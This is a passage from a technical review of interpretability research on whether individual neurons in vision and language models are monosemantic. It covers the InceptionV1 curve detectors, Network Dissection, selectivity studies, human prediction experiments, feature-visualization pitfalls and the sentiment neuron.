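Many of the photographs that excited 3b:379 most were of clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. To test this, the team used attribution, which divides a neuron's activation among the neurons that feed it. The value of a 3b neuron before its ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, 3a, so each 3a neuron contributes its activation times its weight. The team used feature visualization to turn these contributions into pictures, which traced the curves in the photographs. This is further evidence that curves, rather than clocks, cause the neuron to fire.

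Cammarata also labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of 100 units of activation, so the rare strong activations were well represented. The categories differed clearly in activation. Images that strongly activated the neuron almost always contained a suitable curve, which is evidence for purity at high activations.

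Weak activations were harder to interpret because many of those images were labeled as having no curve. Many of the attribution pictures revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He had looked at so many curves by then that he was seeing afterimages and couldn't always tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team suggested that in such cases the neuron is better than a human at detecting curves.

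This is weaker evidence than it seems. An attribution picture shows which 3a neurons contributed, and the 3a neurons with the largest weights detect lines and small curves. If some of them fired by mistake on a noisy texture, the picture would show a curve that isn't there. The faint curves may well be real, but attribution alone can't distinguish them from errors in an earlier layer.

### Why there is no precision-recall curve

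Researchers usually score a detector by plotting its precision (the share of its detections that are correct) against its recall (the share of real cases it finds). The team decided against this for 3b:379 because recall would have depended mostly on labeling errors.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 0.1% of images show a real curve, that the neuron fires strongly on all of these and no others, and that a person wrongly labels 1% of the other images as curves. The false curves would outnumber the real ones by ten to one, and the neuron would seem to miss about 91% of all curves, even though it had found every real one.

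The team measured how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average activation by multiplying the level by its frequency. An activation of 500 that occurs in 1% of cases therefore counts as much as an activation of 50 that occurs in 10%. This roughly indicates how much each level affects the rest of the network. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average activation.

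The team considered 55% a conservative figure and attributed the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron. Both explanations are plausible, but based on this figure alone, a second function could also account for much of the rest. The figure also doesn't measure generality, which depends on how many of the curves in photographs the neuron misses. To test that, the team needed images whose curves it knew in advance.

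### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

The team made some of these images by taking photographs that excited one curve neuron and rotating them step by step, and recorded how all ten neurons responded. Each neuron's response was bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's activation faded, the next one's rose. This supports the claim that the neurons form a family that together covers every orientation, and it shows that they detect rotated versions of the same thing.

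By drawing curves from scratch, the team could vary their orientation and radius independently. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and the shape's fill and color made little difference. This is the best evidence for generality. It also supports causality, because the drawings contained no surrounding object, such as a clock, that could have activated the neuron instead.

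Tightly curved lines excited a neuron over a wider range of orientations than gently curved ones, because the more a line bends, the more orientations of curve it contains, from none in a straight line to all of them in a full circle. Straight edges excited the neurons weakly within a narrow band of orientations. An edge can be seen as a curve with an infinite radius, so the team regarded this response as part of curve detection and not as a second function.

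Because the neurons tolerate a wide range of radii, they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. The team couldn't test every possible shape, so it tested angles, each made of two straight lines meeting at a corner. A neuron responded when either line matched the direction of some part of its curve, and it responded most strongly when the whole angle most resembled the curve. The neurons also fired more strongly as the team gradually rounded the corner. Their response to angles is therefore probably a partial response to curves. This supports purity, but only against the alternative that the neurons detect angles.

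### From edges to curves

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) list seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four of them, like those described so far, test only how the neurons respond. The other three rely on the weights that connect neurons, and *Curve Circuits* develops them in detail.

A weight between two neurons inside a network is hard to interpret without knowing what both neurons respond to. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes how the team dealt with this. For each neuron, the team made a grid of pictures showing which earlier neurons had large weights to it, using feature visualizations as labels. The team then sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, such as lines or early curves, and diagrammed how each family builds the next.

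The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a certain angle and position. Nearly all of them come in pairs that are negatives of each other, one for light-to-dark edges and one for dark-to-light. Neurons in the second layer add up such pairs, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker. In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond to longer lines, and the first tiny curve detectors appear. Layer 3a combines these into early curve neurons, and 3b combines early curves and lines into the ten neurons the team studied.

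The last of these steps shows how to read an algorithm from weights. An early curve neuron in 3a connects to a curve neuron in 3b through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position. If the two neurons have the same orientation, the large positive weights form the shape of the curve, so the 3b neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along a larger curve. If the early neuron has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, and the early neuron suppresses the 3b neuron when it activates.

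Early curve neurons in 3a also fire weakly for curves turned by 180 degrees, a response that the team called an echo. The 3b neurons have no echoes, probably because opposing curves suppress them.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows that this pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation. When the orientation is 90 degrees further on, the grid looks the same but turned by 90 degrees. Such symmetries reduce what a researcher has to understand by a factor of about 50. They also help justify studying 3b:379 in detail and extending the results to the other nine neurons. However, the four neurons in the published illustration were chosen for their clean weights and even spacing, so the match is probably less exact for the rest.

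### A replacement written by hand

To test their explanation of the weights, the team rebuilt the curve detector in an empty network, setting its weights according to their description of the algorithm without copying the trained ones. Olah says in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that it was probably the largest one that anyone had understood carefully.

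The team then showed the same drawn curves to both networks. The handmade neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but they lacked the trained neurons' robustness to color and texture. The team's description therefore explains how the network detects the shape better than it explains how the network ignores other features, which is a large part of generality.

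Rabiza concludes from the resemblance that the team had correctly broken this part of InceptionV1 into its components. The experiment shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but it gives much less evidence that the trained neurons do nothing else. If the trained neurons had a second function that the team had overlooked, the handmade network would lack it, but the two would still match because drawn curves would never trigger that function. A stricter test of whether the neurons detect only curves would run both networks on millions of photographs and examine the cases where only the trained neuron fired. With the existing handmade network, many of those cases would reflect its weaker handling of color and texture.

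### What the weights can show about purity

The trained weights are more informative about purity. A search through examples covers only the images that someone tries, whereas the weights cover every input to the neuron. A curve neuron has 6,400 of them, 25 for each of the 256 channels in layer 3a, and anything that makes it fire has to act through them. A second function, such as detecting fur, would need positive weights from neurons that respond to fur. A researcher could find those weights without seeing an image that triggers the second function. Weights are therefore particularly useful for finding triggers so rare that a random sample of images would probably miss them.

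Olah and colleagues searched the curve neurons' weights for signs of a second cause of firing and found none. They noted, however, that they didn't understand the role of the neurons' many smaller weights. A thousand weights, each a hundredth the size of a main one, could together excite a neuron as much as ten main weights if their input neurons all fired at once. That may never happen on a real image, but the weights alone don't rule it out.

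The argument that the 3b neuron is pure also depends on correct descriptions of the neurons in every earlier layer, back to the pixels. If an early curve neuron in 3a responded to something else as well, the 3b neuron could inherit that response. But the other trigger would excite the 3b neuron strongly only if it appeared at many points along the arc, in the right arrangement, which makes inheritance less likely.

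The weight analysis also has a technical gap. The curve neurons belong to a part of the layer that first compresses its input into a smaller set of intermediate neurons. To get a single grid of weights, the team multiplied the weights into these intermediate neurons by the weights out of them, which ignores the ReLU in between. Suppose an early neuron with activation p feeds two intermediate neurons, with weights of 1 and −1, and both feed the curve neuron with a weight of 1. The products cancel, so the early neuron seems to have no effect. But p is never negative, so the ReLU lets p through on one path and blocks −p on the other, and the curve neuron receives p. The example is artificial, but it shows that two neurons can be connected even when their multiplied weight is zero.

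The weights leading out of the curve neurons provide separate evidence. Olah and colleagues found that later neurons use the curve neurons in the expected way, to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. If a curve neuron had a meaningful second function, some later neuron should use that function too.

Olah and colleagues concluded from this evidence that any other triggers are rare or excite the neurons less than curves do. The evidence supports this conclusion well, but the conclusion is weaker than the strict definition of a monosemantic neuron, which allows no exceptions.

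### Small changes and tilted circles

Even curve neurons don't fit the strict definition well. In the experiments with drawn curves, barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. The team described the neurons as fragile and suspected that worse examples exist, because the experiments varied only two properties and an image has thousands of pixels.

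One could probably construct an image with no visible curve that strongly activates a curve neuron, or an image with a clear curve that fails to activate it. The claim that a neuron "activates if and only if a curve is present" is almost certainly false for these neurons across all possible images, and perhaps for any neuron in a network of this kind. It can still be approximately true of the images the network normally receives, and the team's experiments should be read in that sense.

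Whether a neuron seems pure can depend heavily on the concept researchers have in mind, as neuron 4a:406 in the following layer shows. In tests with drawn curves, it looked like an impure curve detector because it responded to upward-facing curves but also, for no apparent reason, to two other orientations. The team found an explanation in photographs, where the neuron fired for the rims of cups and pans viewed at an angle. They concluded that it detects circles tilted in three dimensions. It may be a very clean detector of these, even though it is a poor detector of curves.

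Testing with drawn curves alone would have suggested a second function that the neuron doesn't have. A neuron may also wrongly appear to have only one function because researchers tested it only with variations on the concept they expected. For 3b:379, the random sample of photographs and the weights are the main protection against this second mistake, since neither requires researchers to guess the other function correctly.

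### Curve detectors without a neuron of their own

The experiments gave the least support to the family claim. When the team plotted the ten neurons' responses around a circle, there were two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, whereas evenly spaced neurons would be 36 degrees apart. The team pointed out that layer 3b also contains double curve neurons, which each respond to curves in two orientations and help to fill the gaps.

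*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for the missing orientations. InceptionV1's later layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and most of the neurons related to the curve neurons are in the five-by-five branch of 3b. Gorton trained an autoencoder on this branch, with eight times as many features as the branch has neurons, and tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations that no curve neuron responded to.

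Gorton also examined one of the double curve neurons, 3b:359. The autoencoder broke its activity down mainly into a detector for each of the two curves and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that this double curve feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature became weaker and the two single curve features became stronger. This fits the idea that the neuron combines two separate curve features, but the trend is only suggestive because the penalty affects how an autoencoder divides up activity. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents its results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

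If the missing detectors are real, the ten neurons aren't the complete family, because the network represents some orientations with combinations of neurons. At least one of those neurons appears to be polysemantic. Each of the ten could still respond only to curves at one angle, but someone who listed only the ten would miss part of how the network detects curves.

The features also extend beyond a single branch. When Gorton later trained autoencoders on all of layer 3b, even the feature most concentrated in the five-by-five branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there. Curve features were among the most concentrated. Autoencoders trained on a single branch, like the ones that found the missing detectors, can therefore fail to capture features that span several.

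In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, question whether it makes sense to count curve detectors at all. They agree that the neurons leave gaps and that autoencoder features fill most of them, but argue that both cut orientation, which is continuous, into pieces. They trained a different kind of autoencoder, in which a feature is a block of several dimensions instead of a single direction. One block with 16 dimensions covered all orientations, and its output moved around a closed loop as a drawn curve rotated.

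Fel and colleagues broke this loop down into regular waves. The first repeats once per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variance. The second repeats twice and accounts for 18%, and the third repeats three times and accounts for 12%. Each wave needs two numbers, a sine and a cosine, so six numbers account for 89% of the variance in how the block represents orientation.

On this view, a gap between two neurons may matter less than it seems. Ten neurons with broad, overlapping responses could in principle encode those six numbers, and later layers could infer an orientation between two neurons from how strongly each fires. Similarly, the human eye has no receptor for yellow and detects it by comparing the responses of receptors for other colors. The finding calls for caution, though, because the method looks for blocks, so finding one is partly a consequence of the design, and because any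 smooth response to orientation can be described with a few slow waves. To address the second problem, Fel and colleagues compared the result with a random baseline, and the observed pattern was far from it.

If they are right, curve orientation is one continuous feature, and the ten neurons are a convenient way to divide it. Each neuron can still be monosemantic in the ordinary sense, because it fires for similar curves and nothing obviously unrelated. But the network's basic unit would then be the whole loop, which no single neuron represents.

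### Curves in other networks

Olah and colleagues show examples of curve neurons in three convolutional networks besides InceptionV1 (AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet), and report that curve neurons also form in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They describe this evidence as anecdotal because nobody had run the full set of experiments on those neurons.

In their work on equivariance, Olah and colleagues also trained a network that forced half of its neurons to have 16 rotated copies. It learned curve detectors too, which they count as a successful prediction. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so only the appearance of curve detectors is informative. However, the network classified images very badly because the team had made no effort to tune it.

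Vision transformers, which process images with the architecture used in language models, also combine lines into curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a detector for the upper half of a curve back to simpler curve detectors, and those back to line detectors, much as in InceptionV1. However, the detectors in the transformer are learned features rather than single neurons. The computation seems to recur across very different architectures, but the evidence that single neurons carry it out comes from convolutional networks.

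## Surveys of whole vision models

*Curve Detectors*, the 2020 study of the curve neurons, does not present them as typical and acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful. Most of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand neurons are probably harder to test than the curve neurons. Surveying a whole network requires a method that works on any neuron and doesn't take months for each. The methods used so far are fast because they test much less than the curve experiments did.

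### Matching neurons to labeled images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each neuron as a detector for one kind of thing in a picture and measured how well it marked that thing. They merged several image collections into one with 1,197 labeled concepts, including colors, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels showed which pixels belonged to the concept.

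For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Wherever the neuron exceeded this level, they counted it as active. They then compared the active region with the labeled region of every concept, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions never overlap. A neuron counted as a detector if its highest score for any concept exceeded 0.04, and it was labeled with that concept.

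The team checked these labels against human judgment on a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognize types of places. Raters saw the image patches that most activated a neuron and decided whether a phrase, supplied by either a person or the automatic method, described most of them.

| Layer | Neurons that people could describe | Share of those with an acceptable automatic label |
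| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% |

In the last of these layers, people could describe about three quarters of the neurons, and the automatic label was acceptable for a little over half. Both figures are generous estimates of how many neurons are monosemantic, because raters saw only 15 images per neuron, all from the very top of its activation range, and a description had to fit only most of them. A neuron could pass even if five of the 15 images had a different trigger, or if a second trigger appeared only among weaker activations.

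The same study gives good evidence that single neurons are the right place to look for concepts. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaced each neuron with a mixture of all 256. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotation destroyed no information. In the longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the later layers on both the rotated and the original activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Training had therefore aligned concepts with single neurons even though the later layers could have worked almost as well with mixtures.

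### What a match proves

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to VGG-16, a larger network trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. This time another network outlined the concepts, which raised their number to 1,825, and a neuron counted as active at the 1% of positions where it responded most strongly. The 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer included detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. Several neurons can match the same concept, so we can't work out from these counts what share of the neurons matched one.

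A match can also be quite loose. If a concept and a neuron's active region each cover 1% of all positions, an IoU of 0.04 requires only 7.7% of the active region to lie on the concept. That is nearly eight times what chance would give, but the other 92% could be anything. Conversely, a neuron with the same size of active region that fired only on sky would score at most 0.033 in a collection where sky covered 30% of the area, so it would not count as a sky detector. IoU depends on both how much of the active region lies on the concept and how much of the concept the region covers, and a low score doesn't show which is lacking. Part of the mismatch may also come from the network that drew the outlines, whose average IoU on objects was only 23.4%.

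For example, neuron 150 had an IoU of 0.09 with airplanes, although "airplane" was not among the scene types that the network had learned. Bau and colleagues tested the neuron on ImageNet, which has two airplane classes out of 1,000. With a single cut-off, it distinguished airplanes from other images with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on airplanes and on other images.

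That is impressive for a single neuron that nobody trained to detect airplanes. But if it had the same error rate on airplanes and non-airplanes, 14.4% of the non-airplanes would exceed the cut-off. Since non-airplanes are 499 times as common, about 84 of them would pass for every airplane that did. A higher cut-off would exclude many of them but also miss more airplanes. "Airplane detector" is therefore a fair description of what the neuron does best, but it leaves out much of what makes the neuron fire.

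### Removing neurons

A neuron might match a concept by coincidence, without the network using it. To test this, Bau and colleagues set neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one type of scene from all the others. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this test.

The four neurons whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered that accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important neurons lowered it to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 scene types barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7%. Results were similar for the other scene types, with an average accuracy of 53.0% after removing each one's 20 most important neurons.

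These results make coincidence very unlikely, but they don't show whether each neuron detects only one concept, because zeroing a neuron removes all its functions at once. Each of the 365 scene types has 20 important neurons, so the average neuron in the layer is important to about 14 scene types. We'd expect this both of a snow neuron that helps with ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, and of a neuron that detects snow and bathtubs.

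Image-generating networks allow a slightly better test, because one can remove neurons and see what else changes in the picture. Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree-matching neurons from a network that generates church scenes. The area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed the same, and parts of them that trees had hidden came into view. So these neurons, at least as a group, seem to do little besides draw trees. But nearly half of the tree area remained, which means other neurons also help draw them.

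### Selective neurons and important neurons

Other research seemed to show that neurons that appear to respond to only one thing don't matter to a network's performance. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured class selectivity, or how much more strongly a neuron responds to one of the network's output classes than to the others. They removed neurons from several image classifiers and found that selectivity poorly predicted how much each removal harmed the network. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, more selective channels were less important, with a correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

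Removing one neuron at a time can mislead if other neurons do the same job, and it can't show whether a network needed selective neurons to learn. Leavitt and Morcos made both criticisms in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) and instead added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalizes selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they summarized the results as showing that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. They suggested that looking for it in single neurons may be a "red herring". Timing may matter, however, because *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs (passes through the training data).

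These findings are compatible with the ski resort result because class selectivity and monosemanticity are different properties. A neuron that fires only for snow is monosemantic, but it responds to many classes, so its class selectivity is low. A curve neuron is even less selective. In VGG-16, neurons that were important to many scene types matched concepts better than neurons that were important to one type or none. The selectivity studies are good evidence against looking for one neuron per output class, but they provide very little evidence about neurons for the parts and properties that a network combines to recognize a class.

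### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

Labels and IoU scores depend on a fixed list of concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided the list by asking people to predict a unit's responses instead of describing them. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. The team recorded more than 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units from nine models.

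With natural images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, which is equivalent to knowing the answer in 60% of trials and guessing in the rest. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved people's accuracy. People did slightly worse with the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), than with GoogLeNet. For the transformers, the team tested units in the feedforward layers, the counterpart of a language model's MLP blocks. This makes the study one of the few direct comparisons between single units in convolutional networks and vision transformers.

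The comparison is not quite even, because in the other convolutional networks the team also sampled units from normalization layers and from the outputs of whole blocks. Some of these have no nonlinearity of their own, which removes the main reason to expect one concept per unit. A gap between architectures could therefore partly reflect which units the team sampled.

The 80% accuracy came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. The team repeated the experiment on two of the models with less extreme images, and accuracy dropped sharply even when these came from the 99th percentile. Such images still activate the unit strongly, but about 12,800 of the 1.28 million images in the collection activate it more, so people had learned what the most strongly activating images looked like and little else.

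Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the images that activate a unit more weakly might belong to a separate kind of behavior. They argued against this because the distribution of activations has a single smooth peak. I don't think this settles the question, since different triggers that activate the unit to overlapping degrees would also produce a single smooth peak.

 

The units behave much like the toy-model neurons of Elhage and colleagues that served one main feature and, more weakly, several others.

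The task also doesn't test whether a neuron responds to only one concept. A neuron that fires equally for cat faces and car fronts could get a perfect score, because the nine examples would include both and participants would pick whichever new image showed a cat or a car. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures polysemanticity more directly, by automatically looking for several distinct meanings among a unit's example images, and compares this measure with human perception in user studies. The measure still depends on which example images are used.

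A 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the human participants with a program that judges how similar two images look. For single units, the program's scores correlated with human scores at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. In the models whose units varied most in score, a distinct group of units scored near chance.

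They also found that wider layers scored higher. Superposition would predict this, since features don't have to share neurons as much in a layer with more neurons, but wider layers also differ from narrower ones in other ways, such as depth. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar effect in AlexNet, where tripling the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons produced many more distinct detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

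### When the pictures mislead

Much of what researchers believe about neurons in vision models comes from the optimized images of feature visualization. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that these images can be unrelated to what a neuron responds to in photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that checks whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. One altered neuron still responds to feathers in photographs but responds to donuts in synthetic images, so its visualization shows a donut. They did this to every neuron in the output layer, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

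Nobody expects ordinary training to produce that circuit, but Geirhos and colleagues also report a more worrying result for the unaltered network. They took visualizations for the output classes, where the right answer is known, and compared the activity they caused with the activity caused by photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity for a class's visualization resembled the activity for photographs of that class about as little as it resembled the activity for photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. This suggests that the network reaches the right output for the synthetic image largely through different processing than it uses for photographs.

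Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the images that maximize and minimize a neuron's response can't, in general, be used to predict its response to a new image, or even whether that response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Two neurons could therefore have the same visualization of a curve even though one of them also fires at 90% of full strength for fur. They recommend using the technique to explore rather than to confirm, and combining it with other evidence, as the curve team did.

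### Cat faces, car fronts and Spider-Man

The best-known counterexamples to monosemantic neurons come from the same research program as the curve neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, along with a circuit that seemed to show how such neurons arise. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a car detector, which combines neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies from the previous layer. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread over a set of neurons for dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and so did not need a dedicated car neuron in that layer.

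Other neurons with several triggers look much less arbitrary. In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported a Spider-Man neuron in the last layer of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. According to course notes from Bau Lab, they compared it to a neuron in the human brain that reportedly fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Such neurons are faceted, meaning that the things that activate them look different but mean the same thing. Sheridan Feucht, who co-wrote the notes, doubts the comparison. CLIP has to connect pictures with words to do well in training, so some representation of this kind is unsurprising, although it is surprising to find it concentrated in a single neuron. The claims about the human neurons are also disputed.

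The CLIP neurons make it harder to count polysemantic neurons in a survey, because their triggers would form several clusters if sorted by appearance but only one if sorted by meaning. In 2026, one of the people who had made the cat-and-car neuron famous changed his mind about whether it was safe from this problem. It had seemed safe because cats and cars have so little in common.

### A second look at InceptionV1

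Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now calls its two examples errors. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press article on his October essay, reports his new reading that neuron 55 in layer 4e detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. Cammarata's team reached this conclusion by keeping their visualizations close to the way real images activate the neuron, and by studying what suppresses it as well as what excites it.

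If this is right, the neuron resembles 4a:406, which looked like an impure curve detector until the team recognized tilted circles. The reading also explains the suppression, but it came after the fact, and a simple shape is easy to find in a varied set of pictures. Following the curve experiments, researchers could test it by drawing Vs of different widths and orientations without any cat or car, and by altering photographs of cats to remove the V while leaving the cat. A pure V detector should respond to the drawings but not to the altered photographs.

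The argument about the car circuit is stronger because it concerns connections between neurons. If the network stored "car" across a combination of dog neurons, a later layer would have to use that combination to recover it. Cammarata reports that none does. According to 高, the team traced the signals, switched off parts of the circuit, and concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to left-right symmetrical objects facing the camera, including cars seen from the front. Their signal then feeds into the circuits for both cars and dogs. The neurons had looked like dog neurons because ImageNet contains far more dogs than cars, which drew the optimized images toward dogs.

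Cammarata adds that he knows of no second published circuit with the shape superposition requires. That removes the main circuit-level evidence for superposition in this network, but other evidence remains. For example, Gorton's autoencoders split a double curve neuron into two single curves, and a corrected reading of the dog neurons doesn't affect that result.

### Retraining the messy layers

The essay reports that when Cammarata and colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since retrained the network with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He judges 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in these versions to be easily interpretable. He attributes the earlier result to a design that made the late layers learn badly and to weak tools that made those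 layers look less interpretable than they were.

Such details plausibly matter. Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet, although accuracy was about the same.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In a small network, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in a larger one, separate neurons covered specific kinds. This is the most informative part of the vision work because it bears on superposition. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share them, the smallest networks should have the strangest mixtures. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, which suggests that a network with too few neurons drops distinctions.

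The reliability of this figure depends on what "easily interpretable" means. The essay calls itself informal and a working hypothesis, and its summary gives the 99 to 100% without a scoring rule or independent raters. As 高 describes it, the figure counts neurons for which the team could find a fairly clear explanation with its new tools. The team was looking for explanations and could choose the level of description, from "sports car" to "V shape". The figure doesn't measure how much of a neuron's activity the explanation covers. The 99% also applies to one layer, next to the output, where we would most expect neurons to resemble ImageNet's own categories.

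The surveys by Zimmermann and colleagues suggest the opposite. They ranked GoogLeNet, the network whose last layer Cammarata's team found almost unreadable, as the most interpretable of 835 networks, while 高 credits the 99% to modern designs such as ConvNeXt, which did worse than GoogLeNet in the human experiment. The two results can both be true. The surveys averaged over many layers, and scores generally fell in the last tenth of a network's depth. They also used example images, whereas Cammarata's team used improved visualizations and also looked at suppression. How much of the disagreement comes from the networks and how much from the measures will remain unknown until someone runs the prediction task on the retrained versions, preferably including the harder images.

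Other researchers reacted coolly to the essay as a whole. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026). Cammarata himself said it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

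### Growth instead of packing

Some neurons in these networks respond to things that seem unrelated, and Cammarata explains most of them by recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one trigger and extends to related ones, and each of those can lead to more. In 高's example from vision, a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli, which seems unrelated to the flowers only if the steps in between are missed.

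Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, they should be concepts that rarely occur together, regardless of resemblance, and retraining the network from different random weights should change many of the pairings. Under recursive generalization, the concepts should be similar in appearance or meaning, intermediate cases should also activate the neuron, and earlier stages of training should show how it spread from one concept to another. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design and tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find, he saw them expand to concepts close to those they already responded to.

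Zhou and colleagues collected related evidence nine years earlier. They observed neurons in AlexNet that first detected roads and later detected cars or airplanes. When they took a network trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes, 117 of the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer changed concept. One switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. The old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47 of the 117 neurons, in texture for 31, in color for 18 and in kind of object for 13. The other 8 showed no clear similarity.

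This fits the idea that neurons move to neighboring concepts, but the study didn't check whether the neurons whose labels changed also still responded to what had triggered them before. Also, two concepts could be similar in shape, texture, color or type of object, so some resemblance is easy to find, and the 109 similar cases would mean more if compared with a count for random pairs.

Even if recursive generalization is the right explanation, it doesn't make these neurons monosemantic. If a neuron fires for both rapeseed and broccoli, its activation alone doesn't distinguish the two for later layers, however the neuron came to respond to both. But a researcher who knows how the neuron developed has some chance of guessing what else will make it fire, whereas they would have to memorize an arbitrary mixture.

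## Case studies of single neurons in language models

In most of the vision work, researchers began with a neuron and looked for what it responds to. In language models, they have often started with a concept instead, labeled examples of it, and looked for a neuron whose activation matches the labels. One reason is that feature visualization has no good counterpart for text, because researchers can't adjust tokens gradually as they can pixels. Starting from the concept is efficient, but it tests generality better than purity, because researchers notice a neuron that fires on the labeled examples but find its other triggers only if they look further.

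### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early case predates transformer language models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict each next byte, roughly one character. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a set of numbers, its state, from one step to the next. This network's state had 4,096 units. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the final state to tell positive reviews from negative ones, the classifiers relied mostly on one unit.

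On IMDB movie reviews, this unit's final values formed two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single cut-off on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. When they fixed the unit at 1 or −1, the network generated reviews with the matching sentiment, although the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences.

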